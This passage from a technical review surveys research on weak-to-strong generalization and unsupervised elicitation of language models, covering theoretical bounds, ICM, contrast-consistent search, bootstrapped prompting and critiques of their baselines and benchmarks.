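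Ye and colleagues merged the attempts at a task into a tree to find out which actions mattered. Attempts share a branch as long as their actions are the same and the situations are similar, and they split where the actions differ. If two shopping attempts start with the same search but differ in the product opened next, and only one ends in a suitable purchase, the choice of product probably made the difference.

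They trained students on the tree in two ways. One used DPO on pairs of attempts that start identically and then split. The other used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree by repeatedly choosing the branch with the highest value of:

average score + γ × √(log C / c)

Here c is the number of times the search has visited the branch, C is the total number of visits, and γ sets how strongly the search favors rarely visited branches. The student then imitates the best path the search found.

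| Average score out of 100 | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong model, expert demonstrations and its own scored attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| Student, pairs from the tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Student, best paths from the tree | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

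The students trained on the best paths came close to the ceiling in two environments and exceeded it in the third. The ceiling was the performance of a model trained first on expert demonstrations and then to prefer those demonstrations to its own attempts.

In these experiments, the weak model supplied the attempts, but the environment's reliable scores determined which were good. The supervision was therefore not purely weak, although Ye and colleagues describe it that way. A real supervisor of a superhuman agent would have to judge attempts without such scores. Parts of the paper also suggest that the students had already trained on expert demonstrations, which would make it less surprising that they beat a model trained only on those.

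The weak model's attempts seemed to contain useful information. On AlfWorld, with Llama 3 8B as the student, random pairs of attempts raised the score from 59.7 to 60.4, pairs from the tree raised it to 61.9, and the best paths raised it to 65.7. On WebShop, the same student gained 2.9 points from the best paths of a 7-billion-parameter supervisor and 4.5 from those of a 13-billion-parameter one. The main comparisons don't include a student that imitates the weak model's highest-scoring attempt at each task, so it's unclear how much the tree search contributes.

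The evidence about agents is thin. It comes mainly from one study, which used simulated environments with automatic scoring and, in the reported comparisons, models of at most 14 billion parameters. It shows that a stronger agent can learn from a weaker one's experience, but it doesn't test whether a weak model can judge a stronger agent's work.

### New findings and repeated ones

The reasoning experiments were the most informative about the effect because plain training failed badly in them, even though the student could do much better when prompted. They also showed that the supervisor's mistakes can be useful if the student can recognize them. The AlexNet test showed that the effect can occur even when the student has not seen human answers in pretraining.

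Pawelczyk and colleagues' results suggest that a student surpasses its supervisor more readily in accuracy than in properties such as fairness and privacy. That would matter a great deal for oversight, but the experiment needs to be repeated with the missing arrangement and larger models before anyone relies on the result.

Guo and colleagues mostly reproduced the same effect in their image tests, but they also extended the confidence loss to tasks with many categories. The newer reward model results also reproduce the basic effect and show that it often persists when the dataset changes. They don't show whether a weakly trained reward model stays reliable when used for reinforcement learning, which a developer would need to know before using one to train an assistant.

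## When a strong student beats its weak supervisor, and why

Reproductions show that strong students often outperform their weak supervisors, but they don't explain how training on wrong answers can lead to fewer wrong answers. An explanation would give overseers without correct labels a reason to expect improvement. Most of the explanations proposed since 2024 attribute the improvement to the student failing to learn some of its supervisor's mistakes, but they differ on what prevents it from learning them.

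### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Burns and colleagues noticed in 2023 that students improved more when they disagreed more with their supervisors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this observation into an inequality. They call the disagreement between the trained student and its supervisor the misfit. Their result covers tasks where a model predicts a number, and it measures both error and misfit as average squared differences:

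student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose four film reviews all deserve a score of 6 out of 10, and a weak supervisor gives them 8, 4, 7 and 9. The student represents the four reviews as equivalent, so it has to give them the same score. The score that best fits the weak labels is their average, 7.

- The supervisor is wrong by 2, 2, 1 and 3 points, so its error is (4 + 4 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 4.5.
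- The student is wrong by one point every time, so its error is 1.
- The student differs from the weak labels by 1, 3, 0 and 2 points, so the misfit is (1 + 9 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 3.5.

The student's error is exactly 4.5 − 3.5, or one point. It learned the error that equivalent reviews shared, a tendency to score one point too high, but not the errors that varied between them.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem, with each possible set of predictions represented as a point. Training moves the student to the point nearest its supervisor among those it can reach. If the student can also reach the truth, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

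This argument assumes that the student can represent the truth, and that a mixture of any two sets of predictions it can make is also a set it can make. A linear model on top of a fixed representation satisfies the second assumption, but a fully fine-tuned network generally doesn't.

The first assumption matters more for oversight. If 8, 4, 7 and 9 had been the correct scores, the misfit would still be 3.5, but all of it would be error the student had added. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. An overseer therefore can't tell from misfit alone whether a student has improved or got worse.

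When a weak model supervised a strong one, the gain roughly equaled the misfit, both on synthetic data and on three datasets of molecular properties. The researchers also trained eight students, each with a different supervisor, to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and used the inequality to choose among them. They picked the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit was smallest. That student was the best, with an error of 1.07 against 1.12 to 1.24 for the others. Under the inequality, its error should have been 0.90 or less, so the assumptions didn't hold exactly. This method also requires some correct labels to measure each supervisor's error.

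For language models, this theory mostly restates what Burns and colleagues had seen. Its new claim is that the gain and the misfit should be about the same size.

### From scores to yes-or-no answers

Most weak-to-strong experiments use yes-or-no questions and train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends the inequality to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that covers both. If mixing predictions the student can make sometimes gives one it can't, the paper combines several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

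Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed both assumptions. They average over all the supervisors that training might have produced, for example from different samples of data. For squared error, their result is:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

ε = 2 × (student's typical error) × (student's typical distance from the average supervisor)

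"Typical" here means the root mean square. The average supervisor gives the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to this student, each with quirks from its own training data. If the student matches this average supervisor, ε is zero and the student beats its own supervisor by the full misfit.

The result is more general but hard to use for forecasting. The formula for ε contains the student's own error, which is what an overseer wants to know, and the average supervisor usually can't be computed. Xu and colleagues approximated the average supervisor by combining several supervisors trained on separate data. Students trained on the combined labels had lower test loss, much as earlier papers on ensembles had found.

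Their cross-entropy version also implies that confident students should do better. This fits OpenAI's confidence loss, but OpenAI had published that method in 2023.

A more original prediction concerned supervisors that are unsure of their answers. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the label and the student's prediction in the usual formula, and the theory implied that it would be less sensitive to a supervisor's confidence. To test this, the researchers moved every label toward 50%:

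new label = 0.5 + α × (old label − 0.5)

With α at 0.001, a label of 90% becomes 50.04%. Students trained with the reverse loss remained accurate even then, while students trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly lost accuracy as α fell. The theory and the test appeared in the same paper, so readers can't check which came first, but the test could have proved the prediction wrong.

The practical benefit so far is small. Xu and colleagues tested two losses that combine ordinary and reverse cross-entropy in 12 comparisons on preference data. The better of the two matched or beat the best of three alternatives, including the confidence loss, in every comparison, but the margin was less than half a point in ten of them.

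### Mistakes with correct neighbors

In the film review example, the student improved because it treated similar reviews alike. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) develops a theory of this effect. If a mislabeled example has many correctly labeled neighbors, a student that gives neighbors the same answer can't copy the mistake without also getting some of the neighbors wrong, which would make it fit its training labels less well.

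They tested the idea on IMDb film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representation, which places reviews with similar meanings close together. A student that only counted words could have reproduced the supervisor's rule exactly, without improving on it. The researchers used paraphrases as neighbors.

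Leaving out a term for examples whose neighbors get different answers from the student, their bound is:

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the share of weak labels that are wrong, and c measures how well correctly labeled examples connect to mislabeled ones. If c is 0.85 and the student gets 80% of the correctly labeled examples right, then at least 68% (0.85 × 80%) of the mislabeled examples have a correctly labeled neighbor that the student gets right.

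| Reviews | Rule's error | c | Student's disagreement with the rule | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bounds in the table come from a tighter version of the formula; the simple version gives 9% for negative reviews. The theory distinguished the class where the student corrected the rule's mistakes from the one where it didn't, which misfit alone couldn't have done. But this was one dataset with two classes. An overseer couldn't have calculated the bound in advance, because Lang and colleagues had to know which labels were wrong to estimate c, and had to train the student to measure its disagreement.

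The student also did well on reviews that the rule couldn't label, though it had trained on none of them. Across five training runs, it misjudged at most 16% of the negative reviews and at most 29% of the positive ones.

More disagreement raises the bound here, whereas a larger misfit lowers the student's error in Charikar and colleagues' inequality, but the two results are compatible. If the student disagrees with the rule on fewer than 11% of negative reviews, it must be copying some of the rule's mistakes, and if it disagrees on more, it must be making new ones. Training should therefore reduce disagreement as far as the student's representation allows, and any gain comes from the disagreement that remains.

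### Supervisors and students with different mistakes

Misfit is only known after training, which is too late to help anyone choose a supervisor. Goel and colleagues instead compared the two models in each of their 12 pairs before weak-to-strong training. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so their similarity score corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

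Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is the extra agreement divided by the most extra agreement possible, which is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full version of the score also uses the models' probabilities.

Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between the two models. After controlling for those, the correlation was −0.35, which is statistically significant but explains only about 12% of the remaining variation. Goel and colleagues point out that they haven't shown causation, which would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it worse.

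Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor has and the student lacks, which the usual ceiling leaves out. On questions that the supervisor answered correctly and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time. They credit these correct answers to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some probably have a simpler cause, since a second ceiling model trained with a different random seed would also get some of these questions right.

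If students can learn from their supervisors in this way, the usual ceiling is too low. But Goel and colleagues' alternative, which counts every question that either model gets right, is probably too high. If two models guess independently at random on yes-or-no questions, at least one of them will be right on 75% of the questions on average, but nobody could combine their answers to score 75% without knowing which model to believe each time.

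The same study suggests that useful differences between models may be getting rarer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. A supervisor can't correct mistakes it shares with the student, and a judge that shares them may not notice them.

Judges also favored models similar to themselves. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

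This trend concerns models of similar ability. It doesn't cover weak-to-strong training, which pairs models of different ability, or human supervisors, whose mistakes may remain quite different from those of AI systems.

### What pretraining contributes

The neighbor theory requires a representation that already groups examples in a useful way. To test when language models acquire one, Yao and colleagues took 154 checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and trained each on labels from a 1-billion-parameter model of the same family. The task was to judge which replies were more helpful or less harmful.

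Students built on the earliest checkpoints, including the first 15 from Pythia, did not beat their supervisor. Students built on later checkpoints did progressively better, until accuracy leveled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, but the improvement they describe is more gradual than the term suggests.

They also found that students did better when a linear probe could more accurately read the right answer from the checkpoint's activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in student performance. The close fit is not very surprising, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on those activations.

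Their theory explains the early failures geometrically. Learning the task means finding one direction among a very large number of dimensions, d. A random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√d with the right one, or 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions, and noise in training hides a signal that faint. Pretraining gives the model a better start. From there, apart from a small remainder, the error after T steps is at most:

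(1 − s)^T × starting error + [1 − (1 − s)^T] × floor

Here s is a small number that sets the learning speed. As T grows, the starting error fades and the error approaches the floor, which depends on training noise and the supervisor's systematic bias. The proof is very conservative. For three example networks, it guarantees success only if the starting direction is within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right one, while simulations succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

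*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) formalizes OpenAI's idea that weak labels make existing knowledge more salient. It studies two-layer networks that learn a reward made up of several tasks. In the strong model, pretraining has already narrowed the location of each task's feature to a small set of s dimensions, and the weak labels supply the exact direction within it.

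Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the number of training examples this takes is proportional to s^1.5. If the data have 10,000 dimensions and pretraining has narrowed the search to s = 100, that comes to about 1,000 examples. A learner without this knowledge would need at least about 10,000. The strong model is learning something new, but most of the narrowing happened during pretraining.

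Awano and Suzuki also prove that weak-to-strong training can preserve the model's other features in cases where standard fine-tuning on correct rewards damages features similar to the target. However, the two methods differ in their inputs as well as their labels. In weak-to-strong training, the strong model generates its own inputs, nearly all relevant to the task, while standard fine-tuning uses inputs spread over all dimensions. The difference in inputs may explain much of the advantage. The experiments used only synthetic data, so it's unclear whether the result holds for language models.

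### Unfamiliar data

In the experiments so far, the supervisor mostly labeled the same kind of data it was trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* removes that advantage. AlexNet was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then labeled corrupted ones, covering 19 types of corruption. A stronger image model trained on those labels did worse than AlexNet for 11 of the 19 types.

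The same paper includes naturally occurring shifts, such as photographs from new cameras or tissue images from new hospitals. The table shows accuracy with plain training.

| Images | Supervisor, % | Student, % | Ceiling, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife, new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue, new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 |
| Satellite, different time period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 |

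The student recovered about 60% of the gap on familiar images and at most about 6% on shifted ones. It did better on shifted text, where it beat its supervisor in all five tests, though by less than two points in four of them.

Lang and colleagues' theory is a plausible explanation. If blur makes a supervisor mistake most huskies for wolves, the neighbors of a mislabeled husky will be mislabeled too, and the student will have nothing to correct the error with. No one has yet confirmed this by measuring the connections between examples in these image tests.

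The paper's remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains on examples that they all label the same way, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. With three supervisors, average accuracy on the shifted images rose from 46.8% to 52.0%. Averaging the three supervisors' predictions reached 49.7%, so more than half of the improvement came from having more than one supervisor.

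### Spurious correlations

Datasets can also shift in their mix of common and unusual examples. In photographs, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a model may learn to judge the animal by its background. This spurious correlation fails for the minority of cows on sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the share of such unusual examples differs between the supervisor's training data and the data it labels for the student.

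In their mathematical model, the student always beats its supervisor if the two shares are equal and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student may not beat its supervisor no matter how many labels it gets, and its gain tends to shrink as the squared difference grows. If the supervisor's share stays at 10%, raising the student's share from 10% to 20% gives a squared difference of 0.01, while raising it to 50% gives 0.16.

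This prediction is useful because it isn't obvious. Balancing the student's data could reduce its advantage if the supervisor learned from unbalanced data, even though balancing looks like good practice. Equal shares help the student outperform its supervisor, but the supervisor may be badly biased, and the student can still be biased too.

Liu and colleagues report that experiments on several image benchmarks supported the theory. As a remedy, they propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This consistently improved performance across ten model pairs and doesn't require anyone to mark which examples are unusual.

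### When more weak labels stop helping

More labels can also remove the gain, by letting the student learn its supervisor's mistakes more completely. Xu and colleagues' theory includes a case where the limit can be calculated. The supervisor is a linear model with d adjustable weights, and a much larger student trains on n of its labels, where n is less than d. The student's improvement approaches:

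B × (1 − n / d)

B measures how much predictions vary across possible supervisors. If the supervisor has 1,000 weights, the improvement is 0.75B with 250 labels and 0.1B with 900. As the number of labels approaches the number of weights, the student comes to match its supervisor and the improvement disappears.

The exact numbers shouldn't be applied to language models. In this example, the average supervisor predicts almost zero for every input, so nearly everything an individual supervisor predicts is noise. The student improves by failing to learn some of that noise rather than by recovering useful knowledge.

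Yao and colleagues saw a similar decline in a simulation of 2,000 training steps. When the student had a good starting point, its error quickly fell below its supervisor's, leveled off, and then slowly rose back toward it. Their formula accounts for the leveling off but not for the later rise. Burns and colleagues had already found that overtraining on weak labels reduced accuracy.

Liu and colleagues' theory seems to imply the opposite, since a large supply of weak labels guarantees a gain in their model if the shares of unusual examples match. The results probably differ because of what the student can represent. In the other two examples, the student can reproduce its supervisor exactly, and with enough training it does. In Liu and colleagues' model, the student has a more compact representation that generally can't express all of the supervisor's errors, so extra labels average out noise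 without teaching it every mistake. A fully fine-tuned large language model seems closer to the students in the other two examples, which is a reason to stop training early even when weak labels are plentiful.

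## Testing unsupervised elicitation against weak-to-strong and gold-label baselines

If weak labels mostly bring out capabilities a strong model already has, researchers might be able to do this without any labels, an approach called unsupervised elicitation. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe it as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision.

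Without a supervisor, there is no weak score from which to measure PGR. Researchers instead compare a label-free method with some or all of these:

- The floor is zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model for an answer without giving it any examples.
- The rival is the same model trained on weak or human labels, the kind an overseer could actually get.
- The ceiling is the same model trained on gold labels.

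A method is worth running only if it beats the floor, and it must also beat the rival to give overseers a reason to stop collecting labels. The floor and the ceiling both appeared before the weak-to-strong design, in a 2022 paper by Collin Burns, who later led OpenAI's weak-to-strong work.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth inside a model by using a rule of logic. A statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text that answers yes and one that answers no. A linear probe then turned the model's activations into two probabilities of being true, p⁺ for the yes text and p⁻ for the no text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains the probe to minimize:

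loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Zero-shot prompting scored 62.8%, or 67.2% once the researchers adjusted the cutoff so that half of the answers were yes. CCS therefore closed 40% of the gap between unadjusted prompting and the probe, but only 24% of the gap between adjusted prompting and the probe. The researchers used the adjusted score for their main comparison.

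However, the loss does not refer to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. It does this by setting p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property is present, and doing the reverse otherwise. In practice, what the probe finds depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

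"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two similar methods on prompts about film reviews, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. All three methods fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

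### How internal coherence maximization works

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the idea of logical consistency but adds a second requirement, that the labels should predict one another. It searches for a set of labels that makes sense to the pretrained model as a whole. For a task such as judging solutions to math problems, the search goes like this:

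1. Label a few solutions at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another solution and give it the label the model finds most likely when the prompt contains the other labeled solutions.
3. Look for contradictions. Two solutions with different answers can't both be correct, so if both have the label "true", compare the consistent alternatives and choose the one with the best score.
4. Score the whole set of labels. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger drops and later steps.
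5. Repeat until the solutions have labels, sometimes returning to earlier ones to correct them.

Researchers then fine-tune the model on these labels or use them as examples in a prompt. The score is:

score = α × Σ log P(label | example, all other labeled examples) − contradictions

The sum of the log probabilities measures mutual predictability. For 100 labels, it is about −11 if the model gives each label a 90% probability and about −51 if it gives each 60%. Accepting an occasional drop in the score helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. With the published settings, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, and about an 8% chance by the 57th.

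If the search were scored only on predictability, it could label everything "true", since identical labels are very easy to predict. The consistency check prevents this. Without it, the search almost always gave every example the same label on a task that asked which of two assistant replies was better. The score's penalty for contradictions is weak, though. With α at its usual starting value of 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score by only 2 points, which may be why the search has to repair contradictions directly.

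Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar's objection. The answer is incomplete, because labels that sorted film reviews by the words "Banana" and "Shed" would also predict one another very well. The method depends on the intended concept being more natural to the model than competing concepts.

### Results against gold and human labels

The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 models. The figure for zero-shot gender prediction is approximate.

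| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | Human labels | ICM | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? (GSM8K) | 48 | 67.0 | – | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 60 | 63.0 | – | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is better? (Alpaca) | 50 | 53.0 | 65.5 | 68.0 | – |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 65 | – | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on every task where the researchers had them, and beat crowdsourced human labels on Alpaca. Wen and colleagues wrote that the findings at first seemed "clearly too good to be true". They ran the search again on a file with the labels removed, and one coauthor replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

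The blog task, picking which of two posts a man wrote, tests something the model does better than people. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, and their labels for the training examples were 53.8% accurate. ICM reached nearly 80%. The human estimate is rough, but it would have to be very wrong to account for the gap of about 20 points.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and labeled that poem the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's existing criteria for a good poem don't include mentioning the sun.

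For commercial assistants, unsupervised training compared less favorably with human labels when the model was stronger. In June 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that a Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained without labels beat one trained on human labels. With Claude Sonnet 4, the two assistants were about equal on average. Another reward model scored the unsupervised assistant higher on chat and safety but lower on math and code. The unsupervised reward model used to train that assistant was less accurate on average than the one trained on the same number of production-grade human labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on math and code than elsewhere.

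Others have since reused both the method and its baselines. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments. With each of four models, ICM labeled at least 81% of everyday cases correctly, and fine-tuning on its labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because they say they fine-tuned chat models on the human labels but pretrained models on the ICM labels.

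Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict the opinions of particular groups. On questions about national opinion, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 71.7% with examples labeled by ICM and 71.2% with gold examples. On American political groups, it scored 81.9% and 81.0%. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did worse with ICM-labeled examples than with no examples on three of four datasets.

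Mahbub and colleagues also made labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. Using these labels led to scores about eight points lower on both opinion surveys, and Wen and colleagues had found a similar disadvantage. This looks like the reverse of the 2023 weak-to-strong result, where random errors did less harm than a supervisor's systematic ones. The likely reason is that ICM's errors, unlike a weak supervisor's, are mostly ones the model would have made anyway, so repeating them does little harm. A prompt may also hold too few examples for random errors to cancel out.

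### A cheaper method that does about as well

The accuracy-matched test shows that coherent labels are useful, but not that anyone needs ICM's search to find them. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues took ICM apart in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) and tried simpler combinations of its parts. The most useful was bootstrapped few-shot prompting:

1. Ask the model to label some examples with no help.
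2. Put eight of these labels, half true and half false, in a prompt and have the model label new examples.
3. Put up to 128 of the new labels in the final prompt.

With a consistency check between rounds, the method recovered 83–100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with gold labels. Fine-tuning on its labels recovered 91–99%. Even random labels in the prompt recovered 53–93%, apparently because they showed the model the kind of task.

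Bootstrapping also takes far less compute. ICM scores all its existing labels each time it evaluates a label, so its compute grows with the square of the dataset's size. Labeling 256 examples takes at least about 33,000 passes through the model, and labeling 2,560 takes about 3.3 million. On the researchers' hardware, ICM took hours to label 256 examples, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

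However, Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's scores, so they had to compare their results with the published ones. When they ran the official code with settings that the original researchers had confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. The later successes by Alizadeh's and Mahbub's groups suggest that ICM can work, though it may be fragile. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a possible reason for the similar scores by treating ICM and bootstrapping as two ways of optimizing the same thing.

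### Three conditions that benchmarks leave out

Math and misconception benchmarks are easy tests for these methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with three difficulties that real oversight would probably involve. They compared bootstrapped prompting, CCS, and a related probe based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which activations vary most. They also trained an easy-to-hard probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Random probes and zero-shot prompts served as floors, while probes and prompts that used gold labels served as ceilings.

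**Misleading features.** To math problems with two solutions, the researchers added a line in which a professor endorsed one solution, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less salient to the model than a professor's opinion.

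Naturally occurring features hurt performance more. On LIAR, a collection of political claims, the prompt asked whether each claim was factually correct. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. On a set of online comments, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, most methods gave answers that matched toxicity about as closely or more closely. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception.

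To imitate a search for rare malicious code, the researchers built training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, and the unsafe sequences downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, no method that used them exceeded a ROC AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use them, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

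Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that scores were already low on balanced data, partly because of distracting features such as length, so imbalance wasn't the only cause. On math, imbalance sometimes did no harm. CCS and PCA probes trained only on incorrect solutions unexpectedly did as well as those trained on a balanced set, or better. Training only on correct solutions made them significantly worse.

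The last dataset mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the math and unsure about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the math, where 50% meant that it scored both kinds of question alike. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some judged the math well. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and some probes simply learned to tell math from politics.

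The same paper tests two remedies. One trains a probe on both the CCS loss and labeled easy examples, in the hope that the easy examples will rule out irrelevant features. The other combines many probes, weighting them by how well they agree with one another or how well they do on the easy examples. The remedies helped in some cases, but no method was reliable on all three challenges. For instance, the PCA ensembles avoided the irrelevant political feature on LIAR but not the toxicity feature.

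The real losses could be larger, because the researchers used correct answers to choose which layer of the model the probes read and to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". An overseer without those answers would have to make these choices some other way. On the other hand, the researchers didn't test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model. They used bootstrapping as a stand-in for ICM because it takes less compute.

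### What each yardstick can hide

A badly written prompt lowers the baseline and makes the methods compared with it look better. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the prompts in the ICM code ended with a stray space. In the text Llama learned from, such a space usually comes before a number, so the model was more likely to continue with digits instead of "True" or "False". Removing the space improved zero-shot prompting a little and prompting with random labels more. On the blog task, their zero-shot score was about 75%, ten points above the original, while gold labels gave about 78% instead of 80%. The gap between zero-shot prompting and gold labels, which ICM had appeared to close, shrank from 15 points to 3. They weren't sure how much of the change came from the prompt.

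When gold labels contain errors, the ceiling no longer measures how often a model is right. If 10% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that is always right will score 90%, while a model that makes half of the same mistakes, and no others, will score 95%. For GSM8K, the ICM researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the steps of each solution, so a model could gain credit for making the same mistakes as Claude. For Alpaca, they took a majority vote of four people, and for moral questions the gold labels are human opinions. A label-free method that matches the ceiling on a test labeled by people has learned to agree with people, which is not much use on questions that people get wrong.

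Gold labels can also leak into the method. Wen and colleagues say their consistency rule for TruthfulQA forbids labeling two different answers true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in Wen's experiments forced answers with the same gold label to share a predicted label. If the model recognized one answer as obviously false, the rule could determine the labels of several others that the model was unsure about. ICM also had its largest lead over CCS, 28 points, on TruthfulQA. The leak probably doesn't account for the whole lead, since bootstrapping without the rule also came close to the gold-label result.

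The ceiling also depends on the number of gold labels. Wen and colleagues trained on 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, models trained on gold labels gained roughly 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly stayed where they were or fell to nearly chance. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the models learned something new from the larger gold set. ICM may have matched a ceiling that was low because it was based on few labels, but nobody has tried ICM at the larger size.

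Even with a fair floor and ceiling, a benchmark may be too easy because truth is the most salient feature in it. In the comments on *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the forum post announcing ICM, one researcher reported that a probe based on ICM's idea had recovered about 100% of the gap on standard truth datasets. Follow-up work found that CCS did roughly as well on such data. When several different methods all reach the ceiling, their high scores are probably due largely to the dataset. In real use, an overseer can't check whether truth is the most salient feature, because they lack the correct answers that would reveal a misleading one.

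Of the baselines for unsupervised elicitation, weak-to-strong training has received the least attention. Wen and colleagues compared Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) with training on human labels and on labels from GPT-4o, but not on labels from a weaker model. Canavan and colleagues left out weak-to-strong methods altogether. Anthropic's 2026 sandbox includes both weak-to-strong and gold-label baselines. Weak labels should work better than ICM when the task depends on a supervisor's personal preference, such as one for poems about the sun, because even unreliable labels would hint at that preference.

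## AI agents doing weak-to-strong research

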